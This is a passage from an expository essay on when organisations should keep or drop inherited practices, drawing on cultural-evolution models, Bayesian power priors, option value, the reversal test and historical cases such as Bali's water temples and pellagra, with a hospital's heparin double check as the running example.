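A copier is right only if the chain of copying behind it leads back to an investigator and nothing has changed since. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023), in *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, set out the sum for a later version of the model by the economists Giuliano and Nunn. If p is the share of copiers, a copier has a chance 1 − p of copying an investigator directly, and the information is then one round old. With chance p(1 − p) it copies a copier who copied an investigator, and the information is two rounds old. Adding up all such chains gives

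chance that a copier is right = (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Investigator's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The first hospitals to copy do very well, because nearly every hospital they might copy has just investigated. Others notice and start copying too, which makes the chains of copying longer and the information older, until copying works no better than investigating. This happens when 74% of hospitals copy, and the average is then back at 0.70, what it would be if none could copy. The teaching notes *Does Culture Evolve?* plot the same rise and fall.

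Copying raises the average result while few hospitals copy. But each hospital gains by switching to copying as long as copiers do better, and none bears the harm from the outdated information it passes on. Vermeule makes a similar complaint about judges who simply defer to earlier judges. An AI advisor that every hospital consults gives them all one more source to copy.

The faster conditions change, the fewer hospitals can copy before copying loses its advantage over investigating. When u is 20%, the two do equally well once about 42% of hospitals copy. When u reaches 30%, which equals the cost of investigating in this example, copying has no advantage even for the first hospital to try it.

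### Copying first and investigating when the result disappoints

In Rogers's model, each individual either always copies or always investigates, which is unrealistically rigid. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added a more sensible strategy of copying first and investigating only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure investigation. Once common, it also resists replacement by the other two, unless copying is very inaccurate, conditions change very fast, or copying takes much more effort than investigating.

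With the numbers above, suppose every hospital follows this strategy and always notices when a copied procedure is wrong. Each round, 90% copy a procedure that still works and earn 1. The other 10% notice the failure, investigate and earn 0.7. The average is 0.97, compared with 0.70 in Rogers's model. Copying now raises average success because hospitals investigate only when the procedure they copied no longer works.

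The advantage depends heavily on how often hospitals notice failures. If they detect only half, the average falls to 0.88. If they detect one in ten, it falls to 0.51, which is worse than investigating every time, because undetected mistakes spread to the hospitals that copy in the next round. A hospital would soon notice that a procedure delays every dose, but it might take decades to notice the lack of a check that prevents one death every fifty years. Keeping an old rule until it disappoints is therefore good advice when failures are frequent and easy to see, but dangerous when they are rare and hard to detect.

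People do follow this strategy to some extent. In *The experimental evolution of human culture*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022) placed 4,800 participants in 180 evolutionary simulations. Participants judged whether a display had more blue or yellow dots. Some saw the dots for a second, which lowered their score. Others saw only what earlier participants had chosen, though in some versions they could then accept a lower score to see the dots as well. Every ten generations the correct answer switched, so all earlier participants' choices became misleading at once.

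Some participants checked the dots at well-chosen moments, and some went against the majority, which kept the unpopular answer available for when it became correct. Scores still fell significantly after each switch, and most participants made the losses worse by following the majority too readily. The task is artificial, and a hospital has more to go on than a count of votes. But a practice that nearly everyone follows can look safest just after it has stopped working, and an AI advisor that counts how many policies recommend a double check is relying on the same kind of evidence as the participants who followed the majority.

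Even so, copying others remains useful when conditions change fast. Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, modelled a population choosing among 15 variants of a practice to find which mix of individual learning and copying would suit it best. A large share of the population kept learning from others even under rapid change. The best mixes for rapid change combined relatively many individual learners with a strong tendency among the rest to follow the majority, and they needed a wide variety of practices in use.

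The difference between that and the dots experiment, where following the majority did harm, probably lies in who makes up the majority. If many people have recently investigated, the majority view reflects what they found, but if most people are copying one another, it mainly reflects past conditions.

### When new knowledge also expires

Posen and Levinthal (2012) argue in *Chasing a Moving Target* that change makes existing knowledge obsolete but, if it continues, will make new knowledge obsolete too. In their view, managers consider only the first effect when they conclude, as they usually do, that changing conditions call for more experimentation.

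Suppose a new procedure would save a hospital one unit of staff time a year, and developing it would take three units. If the chance that change will make the procedure obsolete is 10% a year, it will last ten years on average and save ten units. If the chance is 50%, it will last two years on average and save only two units, so the hospital would lose staff time overall, however outdated its present procedure may be.

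Posen and Levinthal study the question with a computer simulation of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after a slot machine with several levers that pay out at different, unknown rates.

1. An organisation faces ten options. Each has its own fixed chance of success, drawn at random around an average of 50%, and the organisation does not know any of them.
2. In every period it chooses one option and gains 1 if it succeeds or loses 1 if it fails. It learns nothing about the other nine.
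3. Its belief about an option is the average of its own results with that option.
4. A single setting fixes how closely its choices follow its beliefs. If it believes that three options succeed 70%, 80% and 70% of the time, a pure exploiter always picks the middle one. An extreme explorer picks each a third of the time.
5. In some versions, a shock can arrive in any period. Each option then has an even chance of getting a new success rate, drawn from the same range as before.

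They simulated 25,000 organisations for 500 periods each. Without shocks, organisations that explored a moderate amount did best, succeeding in 78% of periods. Pure exploiters tended to settle early on an option that happened to start well, and only 39% of them were using the best option at the end.

The authors then raised the chance of a shock from zero to 32% per period. The best amount of exploration rose until that chance reached around 1% and then fell, so over most of the range it was better to explore less as change became more frequent.

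At low rates of change, old beliefs lose accuracy quickly, but a new discovery still lasts long enough to be worth the search. At higher rates, organisations have fewer accurate beliefs left to lose, and new discoveries go out of date sooner. On a scale where 1 means beliefs match reality and 0 means they are no better than random guesses, organisations with a moderate setting scored 0.59 in a stable world and 0.44 when the chance of a shock was 8%.

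How much an organisation explores also matters less as shocks become more frequent, because it can't learn much under any strategy. The simulation puts no direct penalty on exploration, but Posen and Levinthal note that if it did, an organisation in a very unstable world should err on the side of exploring too little.

They also found that shocks make an organisation's favourite option look worse and bring its beliefs about the options closer together. At an 8% chance of a shock, the variance of those beliefs was nearly a third lower than in a stable world. With no clear favourite, the organisation switches more often, even though its setting for how much to experiment has not changed. People in a turbulent period may therefore already be experimenting more than they realise, before anyone tells them to.

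The result fails when shocks are rare and when change improves the options on average. In both cases, an organisation should explore more than it would in a stable world. In the second case, an organisation that sticks with a favourite sees its results improve, credits the favourite, and does not discover that the alternatives have improved too. A hospital whose pumps, scanners and software improve over a decade could easily make this mistake about its double check.

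A "period" in the simulation is one try with one result, so the 1% threshold is not a yearly figure. Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how many informative results arrive between one change and the next. A hospital that gives thousands of doses a year can learn a good deal about delays and common errors before its scanners change again, so exploring is probably worthwhile for those questions. A car maker that launches a new model every few years gets far fewer tries. An AI advisor can also make exploring more worthwhile by speeding up investigation.

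The simulated organisations also can't detect shocks, and they weight a result from period 3 the same as one from period 400. An organisation that detected shocks or discounted old results might gain more from exploring. The worst outcome of any choice in the model is a loss of 1, whereas the wrong heparin procedure can kill someone.

Posen and Levinthal illustrate the argument with two car companies after 2007, when oil prices rose sharply and American buyers turned to smaller cars. General Motors moved resources into the electric Volt, but by the time it went on sale in 2010, oil prices had fallen and the case for it had weakened. Ford mostly refined engines and designs it already had, including a small car that was selling well in Europe. Posen and Levinthal concede that later increases in fuel prices may have justified the Volt after all. One pair of companies, chosen after the outcome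 was known, is also weak evidence. The simulation better supports the narrow claim that change alone does not show that an organisation should drop what it knows.

### Copying an act or recovering its reason

An organisation has to decide exactly what knowledge to keep. A new nurse can learn that two people sign for heparin, or that someone who did not program the pump should check the settings before the drug starts flowing. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour until the equipment changes.

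Roberts-Gaal and Cushman built a model based on this difference. In their example, a baker's apprentice who has memorised a sourdough recipe will struggle at high altitude, but one who knows what texture the baker wants, and how yeast, heat and time produce it, can adjust the baking.

In the model, a person chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a good outcome and the other to a bad one. Which action leads to which outcome depends on the state of the world. In each generation there is some chance of a shock, after which a fair draw decides the state afresh. There are three kinds of learner:

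- Copiers of acts do what someone in the previous generation did, at no cost.
- Copiers of goals work out what outcome that person was achieving and how the world now produces it. This costs them something.
- Individual learners find the best action for themselves, usually at a higher cost.

Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and the effort of recovering a goal subtracts 0.3 and that of learning alone subtracts 0.4. Suppose also that the person observed had found the right action, but that after a shock this action is equally likely to turn out well or badly. If the chance of a shock is 10%, copying the action is worth 0.9 on average, copying the goal 0.7 and learning alone 0.6. If the chance is 50%, copying the action is worth only 0.5, while the other two values stay the same. In this simple case, recovering the goal becomes the better choice once the chance of a shock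 exceeds 30%, which matches the 0.3 subtracted for recovering it.

The full simulation followed populations of 120 for 5,000 generations, and more successful types tended to leave more descendants. As shocks became more frequent, individuals that copied acts almost died out, while those that copied goals became more common. In some runs, goal copiers outnumbered individual learners even when shocks were extremely frequent. Frequent change can therefore favour learning from predecessors, provided that learners adopt the purpose of a behaviour and work out again how to achieve it.

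Chesterton wanted reformers to know what a fence was for so they could judge whether to remove it. The model justifies his demand in a way he did not, because that knowledge also lets people keep the fence's benefit after the road has moved. A hospital that knows its second check was meant to catch wrong pump settings can replace the check with a pump that blocks dangerous doses. Without knowing that, it has to keep requiring two signatures or risk losing the protection.

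Copying a predecessor's goals has the largest advantage when recovering the reasons behind a practice takes much less effort than starting again. If working out those reasons takes more effort than a fresh investigation, copiers of goals disappear from the model. An AI advisor reduces that effort when somebody wrote the reasons down.

Working out the goal behind an inherited practice does not protect a learner when that goal has lost its value. Shocks in the model change which action produces the good outcome, but the good outcome stays the same. Suppose a hospital adopted a rule to conserve a drug during a shortage. Once supplies recover, a learner who understands the rule and finds a better way to conserve the drug is still wasting effort. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman acknowledge that their learners could neither detect such a change nor correct for it. Chesterton's reformer could, because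 he is supposed to ask whether the purpose is still good.

Learners who copy goals can also infer the wrong one. If the person they observe is already following an outdated practice, they will mistake its current result for its purpose. On a ward where the second check of the pump has shrunk to a signature, an AI advisor might conclude that the goal was to get the form signed, design an electronic signature and leave the pump unchecked. In the model, learners who copy goals do well only while the population still includes some individual learners, because they need to observe someone who has found out what works.

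## How to combine old evidence with new and count the cost of error

After a hospital changes its equipment, it usually has a long record from before the change and a short one from after it. If it combines the two, the old results outweigh the new ones, but discarding the old record leaves it with only a handful of cases. Statisticians who run clinical trials face the same problem when they have results from earlier trials of a drug, and they have developed ways to give the old evidence partial weight.

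### A discount for old cases

The *power prior*, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, counts each old case as a fraction of a new one. This fraction is called the discount weight, a. If a is 0.1, ten old cases count as much as one new case. If a is 1, old and new cases count equally, and if a is 0, the old cases are ignored. The method is called a power prior because it raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable those data are under each possible success rate) to the power a. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* rules out weights above 1, since it generally makes no sense to count an old case for more than a new one.

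Suppose the hospital with the heparin rule runs drills in which a trainer enters a wrong setting on a pump and a second nurse checks it. With the old pumps, the second nurse caught the mistake in 160 of 200 drills. The hospital then bought pumps with a different screen, and since then second nurses have caught 10 of 20. If the hospital starts from a flat prior, which treats every catch rate as equally likely, its estimate for the new pumps is

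(11 + 160a) / (22 + 200a)

| Discount weight a | The 200 old drills count as | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 new ones | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Now suppose a pharmacist who checks the settings remotely would catch 65% of mistakes at the same cost. The hospital should keep the second nurse if the weight a is above 0.11, but the pharmacist is better if it is below that.

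Nobody can say with confidence whether a should be 0.1 or 0.2, and *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* warns that the weight can be hard to elicit. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes one remedy, which is to repeat the analysis with several fixed weights. An AI advisor can also report the flip point. The staff then only have to judge whether nine drills on the old pumps tell them more or less than one drill on the new pumps. A nurse who has used both can probably answer that, at least if the new screen is nearly identical to the old one or completely different.

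There is also a formula for the best weight. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, asked which weight predicts the new results best on average. For a single success rate, the answer is

a = 1 / (2ND + 1)

where N is the number of old cases and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the old success rate is from the current one. With 200 old drills and an old catch rate of 80%, the formula gives these weights:

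| True catch rate now | D | Best weight | The 200 old drills count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 200 new ones |
| 75% | 0.007 | 0.26 | 53 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 0.09 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.193 | 0.013 | 3 |

The weights fall surprisingly fast. A longer record doesn't help much, because any difference between the old and new rates limits how much the old cases can count. If the catch rate has slipped from 80% to 70%, 20,000 old drills would count for only about as much as 19 new ones. An advisor that has reason to think the rate has changed should therefore not put much weight on the size of the historical record.

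The difficulty is that the hospital would need to know how far the rate has moved, which is what it wants to find out. Reznik replies that a rough estimate will do, because predictions get only slightly worse when the weight is off by a factor of two. But an error of that size can still change the advice. Weights of 0.09 and 0.18 give about equally good predictions, yet they fall on opposite sides of the flip point.

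Reznik also found that discounting all the old cases is better than keeping a few at full weight. The analyst doesn't need to lower the weight as new results come in, because the new cases gradually outnumber the old ones. Both results assume that conditions changed once and then stayed the same. If conditions keep changing, which is what a high u means, this year's cases also go out of date, and a weight that declines with age makes sense again.

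Drug regulators already accept this kind of borrowing. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) cites the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat gut infections. The trial's main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product. In another case, companies wanted to use adult results to support two diabetes drugs for children. The reviewers noted that the disease progresses differently in children, but they allowed the borrowing because the underlying biology is similar. That judgment required medical knowledge that no formula for *a* could supply.

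### Letting the new results set the weight

An analyst can also let the new results adjust the weight given to the old record, which statisticians call dynamic borrowing. A *robust mixture prior* starts with two assumptions, that the old record still applies in full and that it is worthless. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes these as competing models and the weight on the second as a measure of skepticism. Each new result then shifts probability towards whichever assumption predicted it better.

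If the hospital starts 90% sure that the old drills still apply, and second nurses then catch exactly half of the mistakes on the new pumps, its beliefs change as follows.

| Caught on the new pumps | Chance that the old record applies | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No drills yet | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

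After four drills the hospital's estimate has barely changed, although its nurses caught only two of the four mistakes. This is reasonable because that result has a probability of about 0.16 if the old record applies and 0.20 if it is worthless, so it hardly favours either assumption. By forty drills the old record has almost no influence.

Early on, when there are hardly any data, the answer depends mostly on the starting weight, so someone still has to judge how much to trust the past. After the same four drills, a hospital that began at 0.5 instead of 0.9 would estimate a catch rate of 0.63 and switch to the pharmacist, while the hospital that began at 0.9 would keep the second nurse.

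The method reacts faster when there is less old evidence and when the new evidence conflicts with it more. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) uses the example of a trial that borrowed data on 179 placebo patients from eight earlier trials. The earlier data implied that about a quarter of placebo patients would improve. Only one of the six new placebo patients improved, but if four had, the weight on the old evidence would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.475.

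*Change-point detection* looks for the moment when a rate shifted. In its simplest form, it compares two explanations of the results since some date, that the catch rate is still 80% or that it has dropped to 50%. Each missed mistake multiplies the odds of a drop by 2.5, and each catch multiplies them by 0.625. If the hospital starts by giving a drop a 1% chance and nurses then catch half the mistakes, it takes about 21 drills to reach even odds. For a drop from 80% to 70%, it would take about 160. A more sensitive detector would detect a drop sooner but raise more false alarms.

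A third approach treats the weight a as unknown and learns it from the data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that, as data accumulate, the learned weight goes to zero if the two records differ at all, but does not settle at one even if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) states the second result in its title. Reznik considers the fall to zero correct, since the best weight also shrinks as the old record grows, but considers the failure to settle at one a real loss. An advisor that learns its weight this way will discard some good evidence when nothing has changed.

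All these methods are slowest just after a change, when people most want advice. If conditions change every twenty cases, the methods may never catch up. The best remedy is information that doesn't come from outcomes. The hospital knows when the new pumps arrived and can see that the screen is different, so it has no reason to start from a 1% chance of a drop. It can also run forty drills in two weeks instead of waiting for forty real mistakes.

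### When one mistake is worse than the other

Choosing whichever option has the higher catch rate treats both possible mistakes as equally bad. Often they are not. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a rule is obsolete. Removing it gains 5 if it is obsolete and loses 10 if it is still needed, on some scale that covers both staff time and harm to patients. The expected value of removing it at once is

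0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = +0.5

This is slightly better than keeping the rule, which is worth 0. But the hospital could first try doing without the rule on one ward. Say the pilot costs 0.5, settles the question, and loses only 1 if the rule turns out to be needed, because the harm is confined to that ward. Then the pilot is worth

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 = +2.7

With these numbers, the pilot is the best choice whenever the chance that the rule is obsolete is between 0.25 and 0.94. Two advisors could disagree widely about how much the old record should count and still give the same advice, so arguing about its exact weight is mostly unnecessary when a good pilot is available.

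Rapid change can make a pilot less worthwhile. If the hospital is going to replace its scanners in ten months and the pilot takes six, the hospital loses 60% of the gain. The table shows the effect of that loss, along with two other ways a pilot can go wrong.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 0 |
| Remove it at once | +0.5 |
| Pilot that settles the matter | +2.7 |
| Same pilot, but the delay forfeits 60% of the gain | +0.6 |
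| Pilot that gives the wrong answer one time in five | +1.4 |
| Pilot that always gives the all-clear | −0.3 |

With the delay, the pilot is hardly better than acting at once, and it is the best choice only if the chance that the rule is obsolete is between 0.50 and 0.71. The hospital's estimate of that chance, and therefore how much weight it gives the old record, again matters a great deal.

The last row is the most dangerous because it looks cautious. When a check guards against very rare deaths, a pilot without it will almost always show no harm, so the hospital pays for the pilot, learns nothing and removes the rule with more confidence than before. Drills with planted mistakes test such a check much better because they directly measure what it catches and put no patient at risk.

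### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates their model with two periods. The owner can develop the land in either period but can never restore it, and does not know in the first period how valuable the wild land will be in the second.

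The hospital's numbers fit this model. Suppose developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, while wild land will be worth 5 with a chance of 0.7 and 20 with a chance of 0.3. Development therefore gains 5 or loses 10, and comes out 0.5 ahead on average. An owner who will learn nothing by waiting should develop now if doing so brings any gain at all in the first period. An owner who will find out the value of the wild land before the second period should develop now only if the first-period gain exceeds

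0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3

Ignoring interest, the 3 is the chance of regretting the decision times the size of the regret. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*, or in this setting *quasi-option value*.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. In the delayed pilot, the information reduces expected losses by 2.7, while the pilot and the delay together add 2.6, so the two plans come out almost equal.

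Unlike wild land, most hospital rules can be restored a week after they are dropped. But the hospital cannot bring back a patient who died in the meantime, and it may struggle to rebuild a skill that nurses have stopped practising. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of acting or miss the opportunity altogether. Keeping the old arrangement can also cause irreversible harm, for example to patients who receive overdoses while the hospital puts off buying pumps that would block them.

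Waiting is worthless if nothing the hospital could learn would change its decision, as Graham-Tomasi notes. An advisor that recommends delay should therefore say what it expects the hospital to learn, by when, and which result would lead to a different choice, because otherwise its advice just keeps the rule in place.

### The reversal test

The numbers in these calculations are partly guesses, and people who like the present arrangement tend to guess in its favour. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with much less reliable service. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the first group preferred what they already had, as did 58% of the second. Fewer than 6% of either group chose the other group's combination.

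Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking people who think it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether it would also be bad to change it in the other. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present value happens to be the best one, since only a few of the possible values can be. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence, which many people would not want to see raised or lowered.

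In the hospital, the quantity could be the share of high-risk doses that get a second check. Suppose it is 40%, and the ward sisters object to cutting it to 30%. The advisor asks whether 50% would be better. If they object to that too, they should give the advisor a reason for staying at 40%. ISMP has remarked that nurses tend to find the number of checks on their own unit "exactly right", which is the pattern the test is meant to detect.

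The sisters may have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that a trait may be near its best value because evolution selected it, that the disruption of switching may outweigh the benefit (they mention the United States and the metric system), or that the possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. For an inherited practice, the first reason becomes the argument from survival, which works only if some process removed bad rules. The second applies when people have made plans that depend on the rule, and the third belongs in the pilot calculation.

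A second version of the test deals with switching costs. Suppose a flu outbreak leaves the hospital short of nurses, and it suspends the second reading of drug labels so that nurses can spend as much time with patients as before. If nobody would bring the second reading back when the absent nurses return, the hospital probably had good reason to drop it before the outbreak. Bostrom and Ord tell a similar story about a poisoned water supply and a treatment that offsets the resulting brain damage. The hospital version is a slightly weaker test of bias, because by the end of the outbreak the staff have also seen how the wards manage without the second reading, and that experience may have changed their minds.

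The test works only for quantities that can go up or down, whereas many rules are simply in force or not. Bostrom and Ord concede that it is also less informative about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. And some existing values are better than both higher and lower ones because everything else has been built to fit them. If everyone became four inches taller or shorter, doors and cars would no longer fit.

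The burden also falls only on people who defend the present arrangement, so a manager who likes anything new passes the test easily. An AI advisor could be biased toward the old or the new, so it should also ask whether it would recommend the new arrangement if that were already in place. People find this hard to do honestly when they have just argued for one side, but an AI advisor can put the question to a fresh copy of the model without saying which arrangement is current, and compare the answers.

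### Why has nobody changed it already?

Bostrom also helped develop a test that puts the burden of proof on the reformer. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why any proposed improvement to the human body has not already evolved. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) compare the test to Chesterton's fence in a later version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They accept three kinds of answer, and each has a counterpart in institutions.

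| Answer | In the body | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions have changed | A craving for sugar helped when food was scarce | A scanner now confirms the label |
| The old process could not get there | A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution may be unable to shrink it away step by step | Nurses who move between wards make mistakes when procedures differ, so reform ward by ward stalls |
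| The old process favoured something else | Evolution rewards having descendants, so it never supplied an off-switch for fertility | The check survived because it spreads blame |

The first answer requires knowing everything important that the old design does. Bostrom and colleagues are fairly relaxed about treatments that would make the brain use more energy, because food is now plentiful. They are warier of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does. A second nurse at the bedside may likewise do more than read the label, such as noticing that the patient has started to bleed.

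The second answer creates a problem for pilot trials. If mixing two procedures works worse than using either one everywhere, a trial on one ward can fail even though a change across the whole hospital would succeed. The advisor then has to recommend a larger trial, perhaps in a hospital whose nurses do not move between wards, or accept that the pilot will be biased against the new rule.

*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* extends the idea beyond biology to methods for thinking more clearly. But the analogy with institutions is loose. Evolution has tested the human body over at least 200,000 years, while a hospital rule may have been through only a few committee meetings, so the rule's survival is much weaker evidence that it is good. On the other hand, unlike evolution, committees can plan ahead, which makes it harder to argue that the old process was unable to find the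 improvement.

A good answer removes one reason to doubt a change but does not show that the change is safe, and Bostrom and Sandberg still want separate evidence about side effects. The test is also easy to pass dishonestly during rapid change, when anyone can say that conditions have changed. Bostrom and colleagues look for a specific change that shifted the balance in a known direction. "Healthcare is now digital" is too general. "Since March the scanner has checked the label, so a second reading catches fewer mistakes" is specific enough, and the hospital can verify it.

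## What happened when inherited practices were discarded or kept

Researchers have studied a few decisions about old practices closely enough to say what went wrong. In three cases, people gave up an inherited practice and suffered for it: Bali's temple irrigation schedules, the traditional processing of manioc and maize, and the Royal Navy's lemon juice. In three others, doctors or officials kept a practice too long: putting babies to sleep on their fronts, a large group of standard treatments, and the rule that respiratory infections spread mainly by droplets at short range. Most of these cases are more complicated than their popular versions.

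### Bali's water temples

Balinese rice farmers who share a water source form an association called a subak, and the subaks send representatives to water temples to agree on a planting schedule. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) explains that the schedule must balance sharing water against controlling pests. Farmers who plant together all need water at once, but they also leave their fields fallow together, which starves the rats and insects. Pests take about 1% of the crop when farmers synchronise their harvests and can take more than half when they grow rice continually.

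Suppose an upstream and a downstream farmer could each harvest 1 unit of rice. If they plant together, water runs short and the downstream farmer loses 0.3. If they plant at different times, pests move between the fields and each farmer loses 0.5. Planting together therefore yields 1.7 in total, compared with 1.0 for staggering. Both farmers prefer to plant together, so a temple can coordinate them by naming the date, without forcing anyone. If pests took only 0.2 from each, the downstream farmer would rather stagger, although planting together would still yield more in total. The upstream farmer may then have to give up some water to get the downstream farmer to agree.

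In the 1970s the Indonesian government, advised by consultants from the Asian Development Bank, required farmers to grow new high-yielding rice two or three times a year. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali, and farmers had abandoned the temple schedules. District offices soon reported chaotic irrigation and surging pest populations. The tungro virus struck a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, and a fungus then struck its replacement. Harvests dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly their entire crop.

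According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, when farmers asked for the temple schedules back, officials scolded them as religious conservatives. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing began studying the temples in 1983, and later built a computer model of 172 subaks with the ecologist James Kremer. Each simulated subak compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbours and copied the best. Within ten simulated years, the planting patterns matched those of the temple system. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) describes a later model that reproduced the sizes of the planting blocks visible in satellite images. Harvests in that model rose quickly when farmers copied the best neighbour or the local majority, but were worse when they copied a neighbour at random.

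By the mid-1980s officials had slowly begun to accept that the temples mattered, and the government now supports their role in pest control.

Other scholars dispute much of this account. The anthropologist Andrew Vayda pointed out that the two main insect pests had posed much less of a threat before the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops that began in the 1960s. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, repeats this objection and accuses Lansing of confirmation bias. Dyck, Misra and colleagues, in *Ecology of the brown planthopper in the tropics*, blame the insect's rise on dense planting, flooded fields and heavy nitrogen fertiliser use, and consider the role of cropping patterns unproven. Insecticides also killed the pests' predators, as Lansing accepts. Mark Poffenberger and Mary Zurbuchen, who studied Balinese farming in the 1970s, even wrote that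 farmers had traditionally controlled insects by *staggering* their planting.

The recovery is hard to interpret too. In 1986 Indonesia banned 57 insecticides for use on rice, so the ban and the return of the schedules could each have reduced the pests.

Scholars also dispute who ran the system. Lansing describes farmers organising themselves, while Hauser-Schäublin and the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt argue that local lords played a large part. If lords designed the schedules, Bali is a weaker example of a custom that works without anyone having designed it. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) sets out both accounts and relies on hypothetical scenarios, because the historical record has too many gaps to show how the system spread. The simulation does not settle the question either, because a reanalysis,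 *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), found that the simulated farmers' ability to organise themselves depended on the assumptions about pests and decisions.

The idea that a shared fallow period starves pests is still plausible, and Lansing's field surveys support it. But the rice varieties, fertiliser, insecticides and schedule all changed within a few years, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from dropping the schedule.

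The officials could also have learned a good deal about the reason for the schedule by asking farmers what the temples were for. When Lansing's team recorded subak leaders' monthly meetings, the leaders discussed pests, and they synchronised more in years when pests were bad.

### Manioc and maize without the old processing

Bitter manioc, also called cassava, contains compounds that release cyanide. In the Kahemba district of the Democratic Republic of Congo, women make the roots safe by soaking them for three or four nights, drying them in the sun and pounding them into flour. According to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, they often cut the process short during droughts or when trade in manioc is heavy. People who eat little besides this poorly processed manioc can develop konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs.

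Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, describe an outbreak of more than 1,000 cases in Mozambique during a 1981 drought. Doctors first suspected a virus, and it took a two-month search to find out how far the disease had spread. Published papers reported 6,788 cases in Africa up to 2009, but an unofficial estimate for the Congo alone was 100,000 in 2000.

African cooks have several effective methods of their own for processing manioc, including soaking, fermentation, and grating followed by roasting, although in a popular version of the story, traders brought the crop from South America and left the processing behind. The families in these outbreaks were short of food or needed to sell the crop, and had not dismissed an old custom as superstition.

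Diet also matters a great deal. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* cites three outbreaks in which people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 km away, had almost no konzo. They could get fish or game, which supplied the protein the body needs to break down cyanide. A later comparison of three Congolese areas, *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, also gives nutrition a prominent role. Drought can raise the poison in the roots so far that even the full traditional process leaves too much behind. Families who followed the old method exactly could then fall ill, because the conditions it suited had changed.

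Researchers have since taught villagers to wet cassava flour and spread it in a thin layer, which lets much of the cyanide escape. In *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, 30% to 40% of households in two Mozambican villages adopted the method and fewer did in the third, compared with 68% to 94% in the Congo. The Mozambican women had little incentive to use it in years of normal rain, when almost nobody developed konzo.

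Cooks in the Americas traditionally treated maize with an alkaline solution, made for instance with wood ash or slaked lime. This process, called nixtamalization, softens the grain and frees niacin, a vitamin that the body otherwise cannot absorb from maize. *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which the treatment released between 8% and 65% of the total niacin. Europeans adopted the crop without the treatment, and people who ate little else developed pellagra, which causes inflamed skin, diarrhoea and dementia and can kill.

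A Spanish doctor described pellagra in 1735, and it later spread through much of southern and central Europe. It reached epidemic levels in the American South from 1906. The medical history *Pellagra* reports about three million American cases and 100,000 deaths by 1940. Most doctors thought it was an infection, because it struck people living close together in asylums, prisons and orphanages. The US government put Joseph Goldberger in charge of the investigation in 1914, and he noticed that the staff at these institutions did not catch it. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* recounts that he concluded early on that infection did not link the cases, and began to look at the inmates' food. Scientists identified niacin as the missing vitamin only in the late 1930s.

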